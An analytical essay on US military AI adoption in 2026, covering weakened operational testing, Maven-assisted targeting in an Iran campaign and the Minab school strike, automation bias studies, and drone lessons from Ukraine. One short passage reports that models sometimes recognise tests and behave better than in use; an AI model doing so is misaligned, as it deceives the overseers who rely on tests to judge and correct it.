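On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Most of these are large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to write, summarise, plan and operate software. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what people want. According to Air University, he said in a speech that month that the department now regarded such barriers as "operational risks".

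Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office software, and wanted the intended users to demonstrate them within six months, by 9 July. He told the AI office to measure how fast it deployed the systems, how much people used them and how they affected missions, and he intended these measures to guide spending. Exercises that left AI out could lose funding. Usage is a poor measure of quality, because people who trust a bad tool too much will also use it a lot.

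President Trump gave testing more weight in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and agencies must test them. The others are rapid adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, and accountability. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and he asked for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Officials may classify some of the methods, so outsiders may never learn whether they met the deadline. He also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the weapons to be designed to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

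Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum combines assurance with an order to deploy new models within a month, but that order is in Hegseth's strategy, and Trump asked only for "rapid onboarding". Their complaint that Trump named no office to take charge of assurance and provided no money for it is stronger. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but much of their evidence about the Pentagon is a matter of record.

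### What has arrived

The quickest success is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It began with Google's Gemini, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). By April it had 1.2 million users in a department of about three million people, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, which also describes two of the projects meant for combat. In January, troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, against a column of inflatable tanks. The Pentagon then chose 25 companies for a larger trial in June. That same month it announced Agent Network, AI programs that watch incoming intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon emphasised that these programs do not make strike decisions.

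Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not explained where the projects stood. Their criticism seems too broad for GenAI.mil, which plainly has users. It is fairer for the combat projects, because Hegseth had asked for demonstrations by the people who would use the systems, and an announcement does not meet that requirement. Congress had also told the department to create a place to test AI safely, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that none of these existed, though all three deadlines had passed.

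The news since August has mostly concerned organisation. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing AI. The oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In the autumn the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, on Trump's orders, and took most of its officials' names off the website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that spokespersons did not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes targets and plans for a human to approve. US forces relied on it in the 2026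 air campaign against Iran.

Hegseth's team plans to nominate a commander for the drone command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in some form by 1 October.

### What an operational test is for

A manufacturer can show that a weapon meets its specification, but it takes an operational test to show whether soldiers can fight with it. US law, as quoted in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), requires field tests "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether a weapon works when used "in combat by typical military users". Testing with typical users matters. Expert sergeants worked the Maxim that outshot the riflemen at Bloemfontein, and an ordinary battalion's crew might have lost.

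Two disasters show what can happen when crews misread a weapon system or cannot question it. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had worked as designed, but its operators misread it under stress. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite an official inquiry that found the Patriot's operators had no way to question its output. They use the case to argue for more testing, but the Patriot had already been tested for decades. The case better supports testing crews together with the machine, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

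The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office and gave it a week to make them. Kane and Chaudhry say it lost about half its staff. Steckler puts the loss at nearly 74 per cent of staff and 80 per cent of the budget. The staff figures may differ because, for example, one includes contractors and the other doesn't. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The army, navy and air force still run their own tests, but fewer independent people check the results. Steckler quotes two former directors who fear "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most."

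Former directors are likely to defend their old office, but many who want to keep independent testing also want to change it. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the old ranges and checklists do not suit software that changes continuously, and proposes counting sound results from a weapon's development towards its operational test.

### Testing a gun and testing a model

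A trial like the one the British planned for the Vickers machine gun in 1906 had lasting value. Every gun was built from the same drawings, so what testers learned about one remained true of the rest.

The maker of a commercial language model may replace it after only a few months. The new version is usually better overall but may be worse at a particular job. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Groen's predecessor, expected updates in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He doubted that every update could go back to a central test site during a war, and thought units might have to test some themselves.

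Reliability also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict. A gun that shoots well at 600 yards will probably shoot fairly well at 800, but a model that summarises a report well may fail at something a clerk could do. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long war game in May 2025 in which staff at the US Army War College tried a system called Donovan. When players asked how long a unit would take to move, Donovan gave an estimate from its database without doing the calculation.

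A current model can write and run a short program to get the answer, so Donovan's failure in May 2025 is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026, and a success would have been little better. The more lasting finding was that the programme that paid for the licences could not pay the maker to fix a fault. The staff had found the fault within a week and reported it, and Donovan did not improve.

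AI developers have also reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave better in the test than in use.

By a rough calculation, testing a model thoroughly would take thousands of hours. To be 95 per cent confident that it gets a task wrong less than once in a hundred attempts, the Pentagon would need about 300 attempts without an error. Twenty tasks, each tested under five conditions such as missing data or enemy deception, make 100 combinations and 30,000 attempts. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about thirty people for the full 30 days.

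In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its Claude model, the Pentagon raised the number of companies supplying frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company replaced its model three times a year, there would be 24 new models to test annually, which would take about sixty people all year. Computers can do much of this work by putting the same questions to each new model and checking its responses against known answers, but they can't so easily test whether a tired officer will notice a model's mistake.

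### The case against delay

Steckler, a former army aviator, wrote his study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Using autonomous drones as his example, he finds eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and the time humans need to approve decisions. He expects a war for survival to remove most of these, but by then it might be too late to build the factories and retrain the army. Britain had a similar problem in 1915, when Vickers could not deliver machine guns on time.

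His examples show how widely the pace can vary:

| System | Contract | In service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | 1992 | 2008 | 16 years |
| Fire Scout unmanned helicopter | 2012 | 2019 | 7 years |
| LUCAS attack drone | 2025 | 2026 | under a year |

The navy requested the Fire Scout as an urgent need, and it flew within about a year of the contract. Six more years of development and testing followed, and in 2024 the navy decided to give it up. A small company built LUCAS quickly, partly because it copied an Iranian drone that had already proved effective in other countries' wars. Few armies before 1914 turned evidence from foreign wars into equipment so fast.

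Some of Steckler's other evidence shows that buying things faster would not have been enough. From about 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with an older drone called the Shadow, which was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. Steckler's squadron was named the army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and the army was still praising the idea in print in 2024, after announcing that the pairing would end. Officers had good reasons to report success and no easy way to report failure, like the Russian commanders who learned to "play up" to their seniors at manoeuvres.

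Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, make a related point using the example of French radar between the world wars. France had able inventors, but it spread its money over several projects and, unlike Britain, never fitted radar into its ideas about air defence. On this view, an army can spend freely on AI and still use it only to do what it already does slightly better.

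Hegseth's 30-day deadline can be defended without any history. Suppose troops use a model that gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a new one gets 5 wrong. If they ask 1,000 questions a month, testing the new model for three months before switching means 150 extra errors. People who argue for caution tend to leave these out. But the error rates needed for this calculation come from testing, and the new model might also do worse on the few questions where a mistake kills someone.

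### The case against haste

Rushing a weapon's development can delay it. THAAD failed test after test in the 1990s, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development was partly to blame. Soldiers also avoid tools they do not trust. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat. Kane and Chaudhry's main argument is that commanders will use only what has passed a test they trust, so better testing would speed up adoption. This is probably true of cautious commanders, but others will trust a fluent AI too readily, and testing matters more for them.

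Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist, argued in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that some innovations leave an army weaker than before. The risk is greatest when a service has more commitments than it can meet, because it may gamble on a new weapon and run down the old ones before anyone knows whether the new one works. His example is the British army between the world wars, which placed great hopes in tanks, neglected the other arms needed to support them, and suffered for it in North Africa. Wilcox and Pfaff note that Liddell Hart and Fuller, who had both thought hard about the failures of 1914, expected the tank to make infantry largely obsolete. A War on the Rocks essay adds the example of the American "Pentomic" army of the 1950s, which reorganised itself for nuclear battle and soon had to change back.

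Kuo's conditions only partly fit the Pentagon today. Steckler puts American defence spending at about $1 trillion in 2026, the highest on record, so the services need not give up their infantry or artillery to pay for AI. But the Pentagon has cut back its independent testers, who would find out whether a new weapon can replace an old one. Kreps adds that doctrine and training now lag behind the technology. NATO members, for example, apply different confidence thresholds to AI systems, so two allies could look at the same data and only one might fire. She wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the model version and the evidence behind it, because without one nobody can work out later why a strike went wrong.

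Steckler worries about delay, and Kane and Chaudhry worry about haste, but they agree on more than their titles suggest. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing without gutting it. Kane and Chaudhry welcome much of what the Barrier Removal Board has done. Hegseth listed both security reviews and evaluations as blockers, but Kane and Chaudhry treat them differently. A security review, which checks whether software would expose a network to attack, can take 12 to 18 months, and they would replace it with provisional approval and continuous monitoring. An evaluation tests whether the model does its job, and they would never waive it for a system that helps to choose targets.

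It seems right to draw the line between models that draft routine letters and models that propose targets. The first kind can go into service at once, because a bad letter does little harm and somebody will read it. The second kind should first do the same work as human analysts on the same secret data, and the Pentagon should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. The 18th Airborne Corps ran such a comparison for Maven, but its latest public figures date from 2024. Hegseth's 30-day rule applies equally to both kinds of model.

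Before 1914, armies usually had evidence of how new weapons performed but failed to report it, understand it or equip their forces accordingly. The Pentagon is equipping its forces with AI first, and has weakened its ability to find out how well the systems work. Reporting is also weak, though some of the missing results may exist in secret. The Donovan trial was an exception in that officers saw the fault, reported it and understood it, but the military did not act on the evidence when equipping its forces.

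## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Two American missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon has published many figures on how fast Maven worked in this war, but it has not released its inquiry into the school strike.

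### From a camera to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, the system works roughly like this when the target is something a camera can see, such as a vehicle:

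1. Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition software finds likely targets and draws a yellow box round each one.
3. Maven puts these on a single map, together with friendly forces.
4. An analyst checks the label and selects the target.
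5. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons available by distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

Staffs used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems. Planners usually handle buildings differently, choosing many of them in advance from databases of known military sites. Image recognition may play little part in those cases.

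Large language models, which came later, let analysts question Maven in ordinary language and ask for possible courses of action. Maven's former technology chief told Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, that the models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections. The model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's secret networks.

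Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Jerusalem Post, following a Wall Street Journal report, says that Claude suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source described as close to the company said the military used Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts could be true if Claude sorted and described sites that were already in military databases. The Pentagon has also credited xAI's Grok model with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Nobody has published how often a model proposed a target that no analyst had already listed.

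### How fast, and for how long

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry take the largest daily figure, 5,000 targets, from Manson's book.

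The figure of 5,000 probably comes from multiplying two other estimates. CSIS calls 1,000 a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and an unnamed official told Manson that language models add a further fivefold increase. The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Kane and Chaudhry say the pace in Iran was more than double the opening pace in Iraq, which is far less than ten times.

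Maven's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the main targeting cell of 2003, which had more than 2,000. But it is much easier to measure in an exercise how quickly a staff processes targets than whether it would have noticed that a building had changed its use.

Keeping 20 reviewers on duty at all hours would take about 60 people working eight-hour shifts and provide 28,800 minutes of reviewer time a day.

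| Pace | Targets a day | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 38 days | 342 | 84 |
| First day | 1,000 | 29 |
| Claimed capacity | 5,000 | under 6 |

These figures are upper limits on review time per target, because reviewers also spend part of their shifts on meals, handovers and phone calls. If two people have to check each target separately, the last figure falls below three minutes. Giving every target two hours of review at 5,000 targets a day would require about 417 reviewers on duty at any time, or about 1,250 people across all shifts, which is more than half the size of the 2003 cell.

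US forces did not need that capacity for long. At 5,000 a day they would have gone through all 13,000 targets in under three days. After three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. For most of the campaign the staff could therefore have checked targets more slowly without delaying the bombing. They had less time for checks on the first day, because the order for such an extensive assault came only in the last days of February.

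### The school at Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

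President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, but a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by the television station KEYT said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them at the end of November.

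Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in it. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises it briefly. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives more detail in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration, though the Ukrainian magazine Focus reports the same main facts. The officials described three failures:

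- The intelligence was out of date. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database.
- Hegseth had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.
- Staff relied too much on Maven. They used it to do in minutes what had taken hours, and some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

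The first failure is well established, because the satellite images are public. The evidence for the third comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government has read. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that the software had a gap, although a company may also improve a product that was not at fault.

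The early reports that a chatbot had picked the school look wrong. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a model like Claude apparently played no decisive part, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. Semafor adds that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt the database. An analyst with 84 minutes might therefore have approved the target too, since extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at new information.

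American forces have made such mistakes without Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. These cases are a fair reason not to blame the software for everything, but a faster system can repeat an old mistake more often. An error rate of 1% in Iran would mean 130 wrong targets, though nobody has published the real rate.

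### Experiments on automation bias

Two experiments published in 2024 measured automation bias in tasks that resemble targeting. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers a series of aerial photographs, each marked as enemy or civilian. The volunteers then saw one photograph again without its mark and had to say whether it was enemy or civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and the volunteers could change theirs. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but they usually changed them when the robot disagreed.

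Someone who is right seven times in ten, but gives way to a random adviser in six out of ten disagreements, ends up right in 46 per cent of the disputed cases (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is worse than tossing a coin.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and tested how far a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst changed their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is a problem for the Pentagon, whose Maven system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later. Many of them must know only a little about AI.

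The volunteers were not trained analysts. Maven's advice is also much better than random, so an officer who accepts it will usually be right, though how often is unclear. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has very probably improved since then.

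The alleged mistake at Minab also differed from the volunteers' mistake of accepting bad advice. Staff at Central Command are said to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, which psychologists call an error of omission. Such errors may be harder to prevent, because nothing appears on the screen for a careful person to question.

### Syria and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, covers earlier uses of the system. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected this claim and never released the results of a second review.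 The software detected the vehicle correctly but could not identify the people inside.

US forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose afterwards and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI targeting had already made strikes safer. The finding does not prove that Maven caused the rise, because Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and the military does not disclose which strikes used the software.

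### The Pentagon's case

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, defended Maven in May in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. He said that it let staffs combine their data and "make better decisions, faster", and that his office tested its algorithms diligently. He argued that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, so the best protection is a team in which the machine processes data and a person supplies context and legal judgment. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent in a month during the campaign, though the Pentagon would not give examples of what this use had produced.

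There are good reasons to use software in targeting. A missile launcher may drive away while a staff copies its position from one system to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At Minab, Maven might have warned the planners if it had been able to read the analyst's 2019 note. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. But these are arguments for a better Maven than the one the planners had in February. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

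### A campaign that foreign armies are watching

A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, said the 13,000 strikes had shown other militaries how useful these systems are in a modern war. The strikes do show that a large staff can use Maven at high speed. But Iran could not stop American forces from hitting 1,000 targets in a day, and an enemy with stronger air defences, good decoys and the means to jam drones or attack satellites would put much more strain on the data that Maven needs. Russia's mistakes in Manchuria similarly made Japan's attacks look better than they were, and observers took Japan's victory as proof that the attacks were sound.

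The comparison fails in one respect, because Japan won its war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) adds that the war exposed the lack of a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture. Victory would not have proved that Maven works well, and the war's disappointing course does not prove that it works badly, because a staff can find and hit exactly what its commanders ask for even when they ask for the wrong things.

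Foreign officers will also have to judge the campaign without the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry, much as those in Manchuria did not know how close Japan had come to exhaustion. The failure at Minab was in reporting, because an analyst saw that the site had changed but the note never reached the people who planned the strikes. The inquiry's findings have not been reported publicly either, though Palantir's new function suggests that one lesson has already led to a change in the equipment.

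## What foreign militaries are learning from Ukraine

In 1904 the Japanese army kept foreign officers waiting in Tokyo for months before letting them see the fighting in Manchuria. Foreign armies have far better access to the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They train Ukrainian soldiers, question them when they return from the front, and watch film of individual strikes, so a shortage of reports would not explain a misreading of this war.

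*Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026) draws on more than 30 trips to Ukraine in two years. Buzzard is an American general who led the two commands, one American and one NATO, that support Ukraine's forces. He begins with John Pershing's 1918 remark that war itself was the real school for soldiers. Pershing had been an observer in Manchuria, so his view is discouraging for armies hoping to learn from other people's wars. Buzzard thinks armies can learn this way but that the West may be doing it too slowly.

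### Who is watching

Buzzard lists attachés, liaison officers, intelligence organisations, analysts and lessons-learned teams among the West's observers. The US Army War College, for example, runs research projects on each year of the war. NATO and Ukraine also share a Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), which opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025.

JATEC's *Strengthening NATO-Ukraine Cooperation Through Coordinated Learning* (2025) describes how observations from the war are supposed to reach NATO doctrine. JATEC collects them and passes them to an older NATO centre that analyses lessons from across the alliance. NATO uses the analysis to shape its doctrine, training and equipment plans, but each member country still has to decide whether to change its army. Ukraine and NATO are also building a shared database of lessons, according to the Ministry of Defence of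 Ukraine's *Ukraine–NATO interoperability*.

Much of this work has stopped at what soldiers call a lesson identified, meaning one that has not yet changed practice. *Ukraine-NATO Council discussed work of JATEC center*, a report of a May 2026 meeting, describes lessons that NATO had identified and meant to put into its doctrine and defence planning. JATEC's *One Year Later* (2026) mentions recommendations but no manual that has changed because of them. More than 160 people from 35 countries attended the centre's first conference, in Warsaw in December 2026. *НАТО та Україна визначили пріоритети військової співпраці на 2027 рік* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports their conclusion that armed forces need to change their thinking and leadership culture as well as their technology. This is probably true, but nobody could check whether an army had made that change.

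Western observers see only the Ukrainian side of the war because NATO has nobody with the Russian army. In 1904 Britain, France and the United States had officers with both armies and could compare their reports. Buzzard acknowledges that he writes mainly from the Ukrainian perspective, and he considers it equally important to understand how Russia is adapting. China has its own observers. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how quickly Chinese analysts notice new methods and how the Chinese army turns them into training, purchases and new units.

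### What Buzzard reports

Buzzard describes small drones that scout, attack, lay mines, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio links and satellite navigation, has become part of every operation. Long-range drones strike refineries, airfields and factories deep inside Russia. He describes drones and jamming as established parts of the fighting, but calls Ukraine's AI systems "nascent" and lists them with its new cruise and ballistic missiles.

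He also reports that artillery and mines still matter alongside drones, particularly when weather grounds the drones, and that they stop the enemy from massing troops. He writes that Ukraine still educates its officers poorly and gives its sergeants too little authority. Observers in Manchuria seldom wrote so frankly about the weaknesses of the Japanese, whom they admired, though the Japanese had hidden the worst of them.

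Buzzard mainly argues that "watching a war is not the same as learning from it." He describes learning as a cycle. A force observes the fighting and works out what succeeded and why. It then changes its equipment, tactics, organisation and training, tries the changes in exercises or combat, and starts again. He thinks the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage.

A faster learning cycle helps only if trials can show an army that it was wrong. After Manchuria, the French staff finished its studies fairly quickly and still drew the wrong general lesson. Ukrainian units find out within days when they are wrong, because a drone that cannot cope with a new jammer crashes. A peacetime army has to build that kind of test deliberately.

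### What AI does at the front

Most drones in Ukraine are not AI weapons. The typical attack drone carries a camera and an explosive, and a pilot steers it by video. The Modern War Institute essay that revisited Bailey's work on Manchuria puts drones' share of casualties at 70 per cent, but human pilots steered most of those drones all the way to the target. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI weapons.

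The clearest use of AI in a drone is terminal guidance, which takes over for the last part of the flight, when jammers near the target often cut the radio link. The pilot marks the target on the screen. The software then finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, so the drone no longer needs the link. If jamming starts 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the software has to track the target for about 18 seconds. Smoke, fog or a sharp turn behind a building may make it lose the target.

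Bondar estimated in early 2025 that this kind of guidance raised drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which reduces the number of drones a unit uses for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. The estimate is old by the standards of this war, and hit rates vary greatly with the weather, the jamming and the pilot.

Ukraine also uses AI to help plan operations and analyse data on Russian missile attacks, Reuters reports in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, expects these systems to merge into one network that oversees the battlefield. He predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years if the fighting continues. Tsvok's job gives him reason to be optimistic about AI, but he does give a timeframe for his prediction.

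Foreign companies are also learning from data collected in the war. Enabled Intelligence, an American firm, plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). But the footage shows Ukrainian fields and the vehicles of two armies, so a model trained on it may do worse over a jungle or at sea.

Jamming defeats automation that relies on satellites, but it is also the main reason for automation that relies on a camera. Ukrainian reconnaissance pilots fly some of their drones almost entirely by hand, because Russia jams or fakes the satellite signals that automatic navigation needs. *NATO – Stop Training for Yesterday's Wars* (Kliszewicz, 2026) adds that they cannot trust the function that is supposed to bring a drone home by itself. An observer who spent a week with these pilots might correctly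 report that autonomy had failed, while one who visited an attack unit using camera-based terminal guidance might also correctly report that it was indispensable.

### How fast the partners learn

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, visited Kyiv from 30 October to 3 November 2026, his seventh research visit of the war. *Return to Ukraine* (Ryan, 2026) examines how Ukraine and its partners learn, and how the contest between Russian air attacks and Ukrainian defences is developing. Some of the people he met thought Russia was improving its missiles and drones faster than Ukraine and its partners could respond. Russia was launching nearly 300 Shahed attack drones a day, and many of Ukraine's interceptors were too slow to catch a new jet-powered version.

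According to a summary by iPress, a Ukrainian site that translated his article, Ryan concludes that Western armies still often just watch the war when they should be changing their training, organisation, mobilisation plans and work with industry. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on the air attacks. He spent five days in meetings and briefings in Kyiv, where people have good reason to want more from their partners, and he couldn't see from there what a brigade in Germany or Australia has changed. But other accounts support his conclusion.

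Hoagland (2026), in *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*, compares how long Ukraine and the United States take to deal with a jammed drone. Ukrainian engineers change the frequency, antenna or navigation method, often within days, and the drone may be flying again a day or two later. An American unit can file an urgent request, but it may wait up to a year for a first solution and up to two years before everyone has it. She blames the American delay on a system that judges companies by how well they meet requirements written in advance.

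The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it compares quick Ukrainian repairs with the longest American waits. Ukraine is also slow when it needs more than a new antenna. Ryan reports that many components for its air defences come from abroad and take time to arrive. Wartime wear also gives Ukrainian units frequent chances to receive improved drones. Operators told Kliszewicz that a small reconnaissance drone lasts about ten days of heavy use before it needs repair or replacement.

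The most damaging American example concerns defence against Shaheds. For more than eighteen months the United States watched Ukraine shoot them down with interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $5,000 each, and it asked Kyiv for help only after its own war with Iran began. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, as much as 800 of the most expensive interceptors. Ryan, in *Сучасна війна та системний дефіцит навчання. Частина 2* ("Modern War and the Systemic Learning Deficit"), blames institutions that reward cautious rule-keepers over people who adapt. In the same period the Pentagon quickly bought the LUCAS attack drone, which shows that it could copy a foreign weapon, but it did so for attack sooner than for defence. Two purchases are too few to establish a pattern, but these are consistent with Snyder's argument that militaries tend to prefer the offensive.

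An army that had bought thousands of these interceptors in 2024 would have been much better prepared for Iran in February 2026, but by November it would have needed faster ones against Russia's jet-powered drones. Because some lessons from Ukraine go out of date within months, a staff has to copy the arrangements that let Ukrainian units keep changing their equipment, as well as writing the lessons into a manual.

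### Exercises against Ukrainians

Foreign militaries have begun to act on some lessons from Ukraine. In 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, looked for places to test drones under jamming like that in Ukraine. Most commercial firms had no access to such ranges, according to Albon (2025), *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*. Ukrainian instructors also now teach Polish and German officers about drones, electronic warfare and intelligence, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *NATO officers learn from Ukraine’s combat experience in unmanned systems* (2026). At a NATO camp in Poland, Western trainers told Mukhina (2026), in *At camp Norway built in Polish forest*, that Ukraine's experience was showing how slow their own countries' procurement is.

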